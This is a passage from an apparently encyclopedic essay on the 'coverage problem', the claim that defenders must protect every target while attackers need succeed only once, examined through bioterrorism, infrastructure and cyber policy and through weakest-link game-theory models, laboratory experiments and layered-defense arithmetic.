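# Must defense cover everything? The coverage problem in biological, chemical and infrastructure threats

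## The claim that an attacker need succeed only once

The coverage problem is the argument that a defender against terrorism, sabotage and other deliberate attacks must protect every target all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Writers on bombings, computer intrusions and biological weapons have used versions of it, usually to explain why attackers have the advantage. More recently, some have used it to argue for limits on who may have access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is partly about stopping attacks and partly about what happens after one gets through, but most statements of it don't separate the two.

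### From Brighton to biodefense

The best-known wording comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 an IRA bomb exploded at the Grand Hotel in Brighton, England, during the Conservative Party's annual conference. The target, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, survived. The bomb killed five people and injured more than 30, according to RTÉ's *Brighton Bombing 1984*. Claiming responsibility, the IRA said it had been unlucky that day, but "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always." Mac Eoin quotes these words in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, an article in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, and the Irish news site The Journal gives the same words with different punctuation.

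The attack itself fits the line less well than its fame suggests, because failure had consequences for the attackers. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* reports that police arrested the man who had hidden the bomb and that he went to prison. It adds that the IRA could have regarded the operation as a bungled failure, except as a warning.

Commentators on terrorism still quote the statement, and Borealis Threat and Risk's *Today in Terrorism October 12 1984* counts it among the most memorable lines on the subject. A related idea entered American policy in the 1990s as "asymmetrical threats", meaning ways for a state or a terrorist group to attack the country without directly engaging its military. Clarke (1999), writing from the White House in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, says two events turned this concern toward chemical and biological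 weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons and appeared to be hiding a biological program, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway after a failed attempt with biological weapons. In 1998 the president launched the first national effort to defend against biological weapons. Clarke also reports that critics at the time said the program exaggerated the threat because biological weapons are too unpredictable to be useful.

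The claim is very common in computer security. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says almost in the IRA's terms that defenders must secure vast systems while attackers "need only succeed once." *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" among the advantages of offense, but it also lists as an advantage of defense that attackers must penetrate all defenses. Both can be true, depending on how the defenses are arranged, which the slogan doesn't specify. An attacker who can use any one of a thousand computers side by side needs only one weak machine, but an attacker after a single valuable machine behind five barriers must beat all five.

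### What it means for offense to have the advantage

Arguments of this kind usually end in a claim about the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given result. The term comes from military and strategic studies, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, illustrates the balance as a ratio of costs between invented countries. If an invader must spend three times as much to seize half of a mountainous neighbor as the neighbor spends to stop it, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. If the same invader wants the whole country, the defenders may have to spread out so much that the balance falls to 1:1. Against a different neighbor with an exposed coast, it might be 1:2, which favors offense.

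The essay's main point is that each combination of attacker, defender and objective has its own balance between offense and defense. It grants that the roles of attacker and defender are sometimes settled in advance, as with a lone bioterrorist, which makes matters simpler. For the coverage problem, the objective matters most. Infecting a few people and starting a pandemic require different resources, and a defender could be far behind in preventing the first but well ahead in preventing the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) blurs this distinction by describing a shift toward defense as making harms both less likely and less severe, though a measure can easily do one without the other.

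### The case that biology favors the attacker

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, gives the fullest list of reasons. It identifies five asymmetries between attackers and defenders and finds that four favor offense. Turner (2025) summarizes the asymmetries in a blog post, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

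The first consideration is speed, because a pathogen multiplies once released, while a vaccine must be discovered, tested, approved, manufactured and distributed. Epidemiologists describe this multiplication with the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. At a reproduction number of 2, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. At 0.8, one case leads on average to five cases in total, including the original, and then the outbreak ends. The dividing line between growth and decline is 1, though some single introductions die out by chance even when the number is higher. Immunity, isolation, masks and clean air all lower the number, so it describes a pathogen in a particular population at a particular time, and a vaccine is only one way to bring it below 1.

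According to Turner's summary, making something dangerous might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses for billions of people, stockpiles and permanent response teams cost billions, and the expense never stops. The gap is real, but the comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. It sets the cost of one attack against the cost of protecting everyone, and much of what the defender buys also works against natural outbreaks, which happen anyway.

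The asymmetry closest to the original slogan is the number of possible threats. Scientists know of more than 1,500 human pathogens, and engineered variants would add to them without limit. An attacker can pick one, along with the time and place, while a defender has to prepare for all of them. This is a strong argument against defenses that work on one pathogen at a time, such as most vaccines, but a much weaker one against pathogen-agnostic defenses, which work without advance knowledge of the pathogen. Turner's own recommendations include some of these, such as disinfecting air and surfaces. The figure of 1,500 also overstates the pandemic threat, because a pathogen whose reproduction number stays below 1 cannot start a pandemic, no matter how many people an attacker exposes directly.

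The biological case is most open to challenge on tolerance for failure. Attackers can botch an experiment or lose a plot to the police and try again, whereas for the defender a single pathogen that slips through "could trigger global catastrophe." This combines the claim that attackers lose little by failing with the separate claim that any failure of defense may have unlimited consequences. The first claim does not support the second.

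Only access to resources favors defense. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better laboratories and open scientific exchange, while attackers must work in secret. Turner warns that this lead could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper, more decentralized and more reliant on AI. Counting four asymmetries against one doesn't settle which side has the advantage, because a large enough lead in money and laboratories could outweigh several smaller disadvantages.

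*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a national security policy for advanced AI. It makes a similar argument, that attackers have the advantage in both biology and infrastructure, though for different reasons. In biology, cures lag behind new threats, many viruses still have no cure, and self-replication adds to the damage before countermeasures arrive. The paper singles out biological agents among weapons of mass destruction because they replicate themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide calamity.

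For infrastructure, their reason is "patch lag," the delay between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair. Operators of power and water systems may leave flaws open for years, sometimes decades, because the system cannot stop running, the company that wrote the software has closed, or other equipment depends on the old version. An attacker then needs to find only one open flaw, while defenders try to close them all. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced an impermeable shield despite heavy investment.

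Their own comparison weakens the "one overlooked vulnerability" part. They say Google's Chrome browser is more resilient than infrastructure software because it receives frequent updates. But someone attacking Chrome also needs only one flaw. The two cases differ in how quickly the defender repairs a flaw after somebody finds it.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on this argument. They would let a technology spread widely where defense has the advantage, but restrict it where offense does and the harm could be catastrophic. They conclude that access to AI systems able to engineer weapons of mass destruction must be restricted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the premise more tentatively, saying that one study suggests offense is currently ahead in biosecurity and that AI may tilt the balance further.

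### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the coverage problem has five premises:

1. There are many targets, or many routes to a target.
2. The defender loses if any one of them falls.
3. The attacker finds the weakest one and picks it.
4. Failed attempts cost the attacker little, and the attacker can repeat them.
5. One success is enough for mass casualties, because nobody can contain the harm afterwards.

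The conclusion is that as capable attackers multiply, catastrophe becomes nearly certain whatever the defender spends.

If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts give more than 99%. This is why much of the worry about AI concerns how many people are able to attack. Steph Guerra, lead author of a strategy that RAND (2026) published in August, says AI is lowering the barriers that have kept biological attacks out of reach for most actors.

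The arithmetic does not support the stronger claim, "whatever the defender spends", because the formula holds *p* fixed while *n* grows. If the defender can halve the chance per attempt each time the number of attempts doubles, the overall chance stays about the same: 200 attempts at 0.5% again give 63%. So the argument also needs a minimum *p* that no amount of spending can lower. Premises 1 to 3, with their many targets and an attacker who always finds the weakest, are meant to supply that minimum, but formal models of such weakest-link contests give mixed results on whether they do. RAND does not treat the outlook as hopeless either. It recommends nine safeguards in combination, and for well-funded groups and states it emphasizes raising the cost of an attack and the odds of getting caught, which challenges the idea that an attacker loses little by failing.

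### The premise missing from the slogan

The first four premises also describe burglary fairly well. A burglar needs only one open window, a city has far more windows than anyone can watch, burglars look for the easiest house, and a locked door only sends them to the next house, a minute's walk away. In any large city some burglar succeeds nearly every day. This does not doom the city, because each burglary harms only one household and the next burglar has to start over.

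Being "lucky once" is therefore enough for catastrophe only if a single success can have unbounded effects, which is premise 5 and not part of the slogan. That premise was false in Brighton. Had the IRA been lucky, it would have killed a prime minister and perhaps much of her cabinet, which would have been grave for Britain but limited. Aum Shinrikyo did succeed in Tokyo in 1995, when its sarin attack killed 13 people and injured over 5,000, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The harm stopped with the people the sarin reached, because sarin does not reproduce. The harm from computer intrusions is usually limited too. Intruders get in constantly, and the victims restore their systems and carry on.

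Premise 5 is most persuasive for a contagious pathogen, because the size of the loss depends mainly on what happens after the release. Contagion also gives the losses a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events carry much of the expected loss. Imagine 1,000 attacks, of which 999 kill ten people each and one kills ten million. The worst attack accounts for 99.9% of the deaths. A defender who stops half of all attacks at random halves the expected toll, which is a large benefit, but the ten-million event remains possible and still accounts for almost all the expected deaths. This defense makes such events rarer but does not cap how large a loss can get.

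Premises 1 to 4 concern prevention, which includes guards, locks, screening and arrests. The demand that a defender be everywhere applies only to prevention. Premise 5 concerns containment, which means limiting the harm after an attack has succeeded. Containment can be directed to where harm has occurred, so it does not have to be in place everywhere harm might begin. A health service that can bring an outbreak's reproduction number below 1 does not need to know how the pathogen entered the country, but it does need to act before the outbreak outgrows its capacity. Of the asymmetries RAND lists, speed probably matters most for biology, and the number of targets matters less than the slogan implies.

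## Holding every target at once

The first three premises of the coverage problem are that there are many targets, that the defender loses if any one falls, and that the attacker picks the weakest. Economists have built games around these premises and solved them exactly. They call this a weakest-link defense, after an example by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) retell in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*. On an island ringed by dikes, whoever builds the lowest dike determines how well the whole island is protected against a flood.

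### The price of holding many targets

In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) study a simple version of this problem with *n* targets. The attacker wins a prize worth *A* if at least one target falls, and the defender wins a prize worth *D* if all of them hold. Both sides decide at the same time how much to spend at each target, and neither gets the money back. The contest success function, the formula that turns spending into a chance of winning, gives each side a chance equal to its share of the total spending at that target. If the defender spends 30 at a target and the attacker spends 10, the target holds with probability 30/40, or 75%.

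Each side spends on a target until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected prize. Strengthening a target helps the defender only if all the other targets hold, and breaking it helps the attacker only in that same case, because otherwise the attacker has already won elsewhere. The probability that the other targets hold therefore affects both sides equally and cancels out, so they spend in proportion to their prizes. Each target then holds with probability *D*/(*A* + *D*), and all of them hold with probability (*D*/(*A* + *D*))ⁿ.

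In a contest over four targets, the defender's prize is 200 tokens and the attacker's is 40. The defender spends about 16.1 tokens on each target and the attacker about 3.2, so the defender spends five times as much. Each target holds with probability 5/6, but all four hold only 48% of the time. After subtracting what each spends, the defender expects to gain about 32 tokens and the attacker about 8.

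Adding targets raises the cost of defense without raising the prize. The defender's expected gain is the chance that everything holds, times *D*, times (1 − *nA*/(*A* + *D*)). The last factor falls to zero when *D* equals (*n* − 1) × *A*. If *D* is smaller than that, the defender expects to gain nothing and sometimes surrenders, which means spending nothing anywhere and losing for certain. Surrendering every time can't be part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. An attacker who expected no resistance would spend almost nothing, and the defender could then gain by spending a little. So the defender defends with probability *D*/((*n* − 1) × *A*) and otherwise surrenders. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, proved that the game has no other equilibrium.

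With prizes of 200 and 40, the break-even point comes at six targets:

| Number of targets | Chance the defender defends at all | Chance that each defended target holds | Chance that all targets hold | Defender's expected gain (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 139 |
| 4 | 100% | 83% | 48% | 32 |
| 6 | 100% | 83% | 33% | 0 |
| 11 | 50% | 91% | 18% | 0 |
| 21 | 25% | 95% | 9% | 0 |
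| 101 | 5% | 99% | 2% | 0 |

With 101 targets, a defender who fights makes each target 99% secure and still loses nearly two times in three. The attacker spends less than one token in total and wins 98% of the time, usually because the defender has given up. Clark and Konrad add that even if the defender has a built-in advantage at every target, the defender's payoff is still zero when there are enough targets.

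This is bad for the defender, but the model sets no minimum on the attacker's chance of success, since more spending at a target always lowers it. The defender gives up because holding everything costs more than the prize is worth. With 1,000 targets and a prize 100,000 times the attacker's, the defender would hold all of them 99% of the time, at a cost of about 990 times the attacker's prize. A prize ratio that large could be realistic, because a prize in the model is the most a player would pay for certain success. That may be a modest sum for a small group, while a government trying to prevent a pandemic could have trillions of dollars at stake. But the defender's cost still rises in proportion to the number of targets.

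Lower attack costs also make it harder to hold every target. Kovenock and colleagues note that a fall in the attacker's costs has the same effect in the model as a rise in the attacker's prize. Raising that prize from 40 to 80, or halving the cost of each unit of attack, cuts the defender's chance of holding four targets from 48% to 26%.

### When the larger force always wins

Under the lottery rule, a side that spends much less can still win a target by luck. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solved the opposite case, in which whoever sends the larger force to a target is certain to win it. Economists call this an auction rule because the highest bid wins. No fixed plan works under this rule, since an opponent who could predict the plan would beat it by sending slightly more force. Both sides therefore choose at random how much force to send to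 each target.

The attacker spends a little at every target under the lottery rule but strikes at most one under the auction rule. For example, in one equilibrium of the auction, the defender draws a single strength at random and gives it to every target. A second attack no stronger than the first can then succeed only if the first has also succeeded, so the attacker would gain nothing by spending on it.

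With four targets, a defender's prize of 200 and an attacker's prize of 40, the attacker makes no attack 20% of the time. Otherwise, the attacker picks one target at random and sends between 0 and 40 tokens. The attacker wins 40% of the time overall. If the attacker's prize is 80, the attacker always attacks, the defender gives up 37.5% of the time, and the attacker wins 69% of the time.

The choice between the auction and lottery rules changes how the attacker behaves far more than it changes who wins. With 101 targets and prizes of 200 and 40, the defender holds every target about 2.5% of the time under the auction rule and 1.8% under the lottery. Under both rules, the defender's chance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of targets. However, only indispensable targets count in full. Five interchangeable targets, any one of which would be enough, together add a fifth as much exposure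 as one indispensable target, which is the formal case for spare capacity in infrastructure.

In both versions, the attacker doesn't need to know which target is weakest, because each side commits its forces without seeing the other's. The defender's difficulty comes from premises 1 and 2 alone.

### Ninety-six students and four boxes

Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions with 96 undergraduates in a laboratory at Purdue University, half under the lottery rule and half under the auction rule. Students divided tokens among four "boxes," and the instructions never mentioned attack or defense. Each student played 20 rounds with an attacker's prize of 40 and 20 with a prize of 80, while the defender's prize stayed at 200. Students switched roles halfway through each set and faced a randomly chosen opponent in every round. They were paid for four randomly drawn rounds and earned $25 on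 average.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker wins, predicted | Attacker wins, observed | Attackers who struck at most one target, predicted | Attackers who struck at most one target, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 0% | 54% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 0% | 51% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 100% | 89% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 100% | 81% |

Win rates were close to the predictions in all four cases, and defenders did roughly what the theory prescribes. Under the lottery rule with the smaller prize for the attacker, they put tokens on all four targets 92% of the time. Under the auction rule with the larger prize, they protected none of the targets 30% of the time, while the theory predicted 37.5%.

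Attackers under the lottery rule were predicted to spread their tokens over all four targets, but they did so only 24% of the time with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger. More than half the time they attacked one target or none. The paper attributes this to players finding it natural to concentrate on the number of targets they need to win, which here is one. It is less clear whether this reduced their earnings. When players who overspent drastically are excluded, attackers who struck all four targets earned more than those who struck one, by 6.7 tokens to 3.8 with the smaller prize. Over the whole sample the gap nearly disappears, and with the larger prize it reverses slightly.

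Both sides also spent too much. Under the lottery rule, average spending was 21% to 47% above the prediction. When the attacker's prize rose to 80, defenders should have cut back and broken even, but they spent as much as before and lost about 14 tokens a round. If governments behave at all like these students, they may respond to an unfavorable contest by overspending more often than by surrendering.

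The experiment supports the arithmetic of weakest-link contests and the idea that people fixate on the single success they need. It provides little evidence about real attackers, because the students did not risk arrest and lost only a few tokens when an attack failed.

### Hardening one site and moving the attack

In the contests above, all targets are equally valuable and neither side sees the other's spending. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005) summarizes a model by Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson that drops both assumptions. The defender moves first and spends on target hardening, which protects only the site where it is used. The attacker sees these defenses and strikes the site with the highest value to the attacker multiplied by the chance of success. The defender can only guess how the attacker values each site.

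Hardening one site can raise the defender's expected loss by diverting the attacker to another. Suppose two sites are worth 10 and 8 to the attacker, but the defender would lose 10 at the first and 20 at the second. An attack on either succeeds half the time, so the attacker expects to gain 5 from the first site and 4 from the second, and strikes the first. If the defender hardens the first site until an attack there succeeds only 30% of the time, the attacker's expected gain there falls to 3, and the attacker strikes the second site instead. The defender's expected loss rises from 5 to 10, not counting the cost of hardening. Bier concludes that a site can be so secure compared with the others that the defender might do better to weaken it.

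Terrorism researchers call attackers' shift from guarded targets to less guarded ones displacement, and there is some evidence that it happens. *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* (Mueller, 2010) describes cases in Israel in which suicide bombers found shopping malls well guarded and blew themselves up on the street outside.

Displacing an attack can still reduce the harm. The Israeli authorities counted the street bombings as a partial success because they believed that fewer people died. Mueller doubts this, since people often stand closer together on a sidewalk than in a mall. They disagree about how much worse the second-choice target is for the attacker. Bier says that occasional small or moderate attacks could even be a sign of successful defense, if the defender has made the most damaging ones unattractive.

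Hardening stops being worthwhile when there are very many equally valuable sites. With *N* such sites and one attack, each site has a 1/*N* chance of being the target. Hardening a few sites sends the attacker to the rest. Hardening all of them costs *N* times as much as hardening one, but only lowers a single attack's chance of success. If it costs $1 million to halve an attacker's chance of success at one site, protecting 10,000 sites costs $10 billion, which is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do more than $20 billion of damage. The defender in Bier's model therefore protects none of the sites once there are enough of them, and Bier writes that "it is a hopeless task to defend large numbers of individual assets."

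The advice changes when targets differ in value. If one of many sites is more likely than the others to attract the attacker, the defender should act as though only that site mattered. American policy at the time did nearly the opposite. Congress had guaranteed each state 0.75% of the federal money for terrorism preparedness, and a program meant for the seven largest and highest-risk cities had grown within about a year to cover 80.

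Site owners acting alone make the problem worse. Each has a reason to harden a little more than the neighbors, because attackers will then choose the neighbors, who respond by hardening too. Bier shows that total spending can grow without limit as the number of sites increases, although society would do best to spend nothing. She gives the example of an imaginary technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those of more than 100 stories use it. If attackers move on to buildings of 99 stories, the technology protects the owners of the tallest buildings but gives everyone else almost no benefit.

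People move in response to defenses, as attackers do. As a city becomes safer, more people may move there to live and work, which makes it a better target. Bier reports that in Keohane and Zeckhauser's model, from *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (2003), this movement can cancel out the whole benefit of the government's protection under some conditions.

Mueller, a political scientist, takes the argument furthest. He proposes comparing any program that protects potential targets with a "null case", in which the government spends nothing on protection and keeps the money to rebuild and to compensate victims if an attack comes. Some 34% of American homeland security spending went to making potential targets less vulnerable. He points out that the country has about five million commercial buildings. One program set out to protect roughly 200 of the most important bridges, but the country also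 had some 590,000 highway overpasses. Bringing down a busy interchange might do more harm than destroying a bridge on the list.

Even so, he thinks protection can work when a government can cover an entire class of targets and the loss of one would be very damaging. His main candidates are nuclear reactors, major ports and commercial airliners, and the United States has only about 27 major airports. His best example comes from ordinary crime. When city buses began to require exact fares, drivers no longer needed a cash drawer, the money went into a locked box, and robbers lost interest in every bus at once.

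### How much the attacker knows

The attacker in Bier's model sees every defense perfectly and calculates correctly, and some analysts think governments should plan for such an attacker. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, argue that prudence requires assuming that terrorists will use their limited resources to do the most damage they can, and that they have all the information they need to do it. Brown and colleagues note that al-Qaeda instructed its members to gather such information.

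Mueller assumes nearly the opposite. In his account, terrorists inside the United States are few, poorly organized and often incompetent, and they pick nearby targets. A man who planned to attack a mall in Rockford, Illinois, chose it because it was close, and he traded an FBI informant two used stereo speakers for a fake handgun and four fake grenades. Intelligence reports in 2002 estimated that there were 2,000 to 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives in the country, but by 2005 the FBI and other agencies had concluded in a secret report that they couldn't find any true sleeper cells.

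Mueller says that attackers choose targets almost at random, and also that they readily switch when they find a target protected. These claims are in tension, because an attacker who picks whatever is nearby, without looking into its defenses, won't switch, and hardening a site then protects it without endangering any other. The practical conclusion still holds for the large majority of sites. If the attacker chooses at random, protecting one of a million sites removes about a millionth of the risk, and if the attacker looks before striking, it removes even less. How the attacker chooses does matter for the most valuable sites, where an informed attacker is much more dangerous than a random one. Shan and Zhuang (2013) modeled a government that has to divide its budget when the terrorist may or may not be strategic.

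Defenders can also influence what attackers know. Under Bier's assumptions, announcing defenses is better than hiding them, because the announcement steers the attacker away from the most valuable sites. This stops being true when the defender can't spread protection thinly. An air marshal can't be divided among flights, for example, so it makes sense to keep secret which flights have one. Arce and colleagues consider it implausible that attackers see the defenses before choosing a target in border defense or computer networks, where defenders can conceal what they have or move it around at random.

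Mueller's evidence that attackers are incompetent is from 2010 and earlier, and most of it concerns guns and explosives. The RAND strategy warns that AI is removing barriers that kept most people from carrying out a biological attack, which directly challenges his premise that attackers are few and incompetent. His point about the number of sites doesn't depend on that premise, and more capable attackers would strengthen it.

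### Protecting every site at once

In all of the models above, money spent at one site does nothing for any other. Powell (2007) begins with that assumption in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* and then relaxes it. In one extension, the defender can also pay for border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all of the sites if they succeed. Public health and emergency response are also forms of this overarching protection.

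Suppose that in the four-target lottery an intelligence service catches the attacker half the time, after both sides have committed their money but before the attack. The fight at the targets now decides the prize only half the time, so both sides halve their spending there and the ratio between them stays at five to one. When the attacker isn't caught, all four targets still hold 48% of the time, but the defender's overall chance of success rises to 74%. With 101 targets, the same service raises that chance from 2% to 51%. The service catches the attacker just as often however many targets there are, and its cost doesn't necessarily rise with their number.

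*Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) models how to divide a budget between hardening individual sites and protecting all of them together. The best division depends partly on how many sites are worth protecting. If hardening one site costs $100,000, and a statewide program that reduces the risk at each site by the same amount costs $10 million, hardening is cheaper for fewer than 100 sites and the program is cheaper for more than 100. Displacement also favors the program, because attackers can't switch to an unprotected site within the state. Having a few very valuable sites favors hardening.

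They applied the model to critical assets in Wisconsin and found that its allocation was in some cases substantially better than the state's historical budget. Attacks on such assets are too rare to compare the two budgets by their results, so "better" presumably means better by the model's own estimate of losses. The finding is some evidence that officials divided the money poorly, but it doesn't show how much safer Wisconsin would have been with the model's allocation.

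Bier describes another kind of measure, which works everywhere at once by making any attack less worthwhile. In an extended version of the model, the attacker strikes only if the best available target is worth more than everything the attacker would give up or risk by attacking, including retaliation or lost support. Better intelligence that interrupts plots raises this threshold, and so can policies that give potential attackers something to lose. When there are too many valuable targets to harden, Bier thinks these measures may do more good than hardening.

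Overarching measures have weaknesses too. An intelligence service that catches half of all attackers will eventually miss one who keeps trying, and when it fails, it fails for every site at once. Border defense does nothing about an attacker already inside the country. Mueller's case against target hardening doesn't establish that the alternatives are worth their cost, since he leaves policing and emergency response out of his analysis and says they need the same scrutiny.

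Public health is better placed to pass such a test because it is useful even in years without an attack. Powell also extends his model to threats that are partly deliberate and partly not, such as a bioterrorist attack alongside natural outbreaks of new diseases. Zhuang and Bier (2007) developed a similar model for terrorism and natural disasters. The "all-hazards" approach favors protections that work in any emergency, and they criticize it for ignoring how terrorists would respond and for focusing more on emergency response than prevention.

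### One breach and total loss

The result of the lottery game depends most on the assumption that the defender loses as much when one target falls as when all of them do. If that assumption is removed and everything else stays the same, having many targets no longer puts the defender at a disadvantage. Suppose the prizes of 200 and 40 are divided evenly among the targets, so that each side wins or loses each target separately. With four targets, each is worth 50 to the defender and 10 to the attacker. Each still holds with probability 5/6, so the defender keeps 83% of the total value on average. With 101 targets the defender also keeps 83%, and the expected gain is 139 tokens for any number of targets.

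The assumption of divided losses fits most physical targets better. The attack of 11 September 2001 destroyed part of the Pentagon, and workers repaired it fairly quickly. Mueller argues that the same is true of most buildings, which almost anyone could damage but their owners can rebuild at tolerable expense. He excludes deaths, which cannot be undone, but these are also limited to the people present.

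Sometimes one successful attack counts as a total loss for political reasons. Arce and colleagues observe that unconnected targets can become a weakest-link network because voters or officials define success as the complete absence of attacks. A single bombing then discredits the whole policy, however many others the government prevented. Such a government faces the lottery game with all its targets at once, and could partly escape by persuading the public to accept a different standard. Bier similarly suggests that if the public came to see some attacks as unavoidable or less than catastrophic, the government could concentrate on the most serious risks.

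A contagious pathogen is harder to treat this way. If nobody contains the outbreak, one release can reach people far from where it began. The loss then doesn't depend on how many other places the defender kept safe, and it depends little on which place the attacker chose. Possible release sites are therefore probably closer to equal in value than bridges or office buildings are, and in Bier's model it is best to guard none of the targets individually when their values are close to equal. Mueller gives the same advice for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, but for a different reason. He considers it nearly impossible to protect people at the possible sites, and would put the effort into policing, controlling dangerous materials and limiting the consequences afterwards.

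## Whether layered defense keeps pace with more attacks

In the contests over many targets, the attacker gets one round. Under premise 4 of the coverage problem, an attacker loses little by failing and so can keep trying. When each try has a small chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent tries depends almost entirely on *N* times *p*. A 0.1% chance and 1,000 tries therefore give the same 63% as the earlier example of a 1% chance and 100 tries.

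To keep the overall chance of a successful attack under 5%, the defender has to get *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, down to about 1 in 2,000 against 100 tries and about 1 in 2 million against 100,000. How much trouble premise 4 causes depends on how much each reduction costs. A large increase in attempts would bankrupt the defender if each halving of *p* doubled the total cost, but the defender could keep up if each halving took only one more lock.

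### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. Under the lottery rule, each side's chance of success depends only on the ratio of their spending, so it stays the same if both increase spending by the same proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many real conflicts the amounts matter too.

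Garfinkel and Dafoe propose two measures of the offense-defense balance. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would get the attacker a given result, so a higher number means an easier attack. Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker can expect to do at a given ratio of spending. Both measures can change as spending rises. Older definitions often treated the balance as one fixed ratio, which implies that if $3 million of offense just beats $1 million of defense, then $6 million just beats $2 million.

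Attackers can go around a wall that covers half of a border, so a defender who pays for the other half gets much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border, did not extend along the border with Belgium, and Germany exploited that gap when it successfully invaded in the Second World War. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done noticeably better if both France and Germany had spent twice as much.

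Their model of computer attacks has a similar structure. It concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers do not. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, because there is a one-in-ten chance that both found the same one. The average peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten each.

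The number of flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw also rises as the defender finds more. If a system has ten flaws and the defender has found five, the attacker has to find two. If the defender has found eight, the attacker has to find five. If the defender has found all ten, the attacker can't find a usable one.

When attackers and defenders both search only a little for software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so most of what the attacker finds is usable. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly every flaw, leaving the attacker little to exploit. In practice, developers keep adding flaws, so defenders gain only if they find them faster than developers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. Automation increases both sides' effort, which helps attackers at first, but similar tools may also lead both sides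 to the same flaws, which helps defenders.

They found the same pattern in ground invasions. In their model, the defender spreads troops evenly along a front, the attacker masses them at a few points, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at one point. Suppose that limit is one unit, the front has ten points, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's numbers to break through at any of them. If both armies have two units, or both have three, 1.2 units break through. If both have five, nobody does, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can fit only one, so the defender can stop the attack without filling the front.

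Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to make rising investment favor attackers at first and defenders later:

- An attack on a fully covered point almost always fails.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where the defender's coverage is thin.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at one.

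Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits half the time. On average, a quarter of the missiles get past, or 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100, so doubling both arsenals doubles the number that get past. To prevent this, the ship would need something like a continuous wall of interceptors, but it can store only so many, and interceptors fired in such numbers would interfere with one another and might hit friendly forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers to keep favoring the attacker. They think saturation is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in a row, but they are far from certain.

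The second condition is also where the coverage problem is most likely to hold. One program has a finite number of flaws, but a country's buildings and the possible pathogens are too numerous to cover one by one. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and terrorism to future work and modeled only a single round of conflict.

### Layers that an attacker must pass in a row

Layered defense, in which an attack must pass several barriers in a row, is another way to lower *p*. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how many more layers a defender needs as attacks multiply. Lohn had AI-driven computer attacks in mind. Worms and botnets already attack on a huge scale, but each copy uses the same technique, so a target that stops one usually stops them all. AI could make every attempt different, and so closer to independent of the others.

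The model is based on Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019), which describes two ways of using layers. In one, the blockade, the defender needs at least one layer to hold. If each of *n* layers fails independently with probability *q*, an attempt gets through all of them with probability *q*ⁿ, which replaces *p* in the formula for repeated tries. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time leave about a 0.1% chance that any of five attempts succeeds. To keep the risk that low, the defender needs 17 layers against 1,000 attempts, 25 against a million and 33 against a billion.

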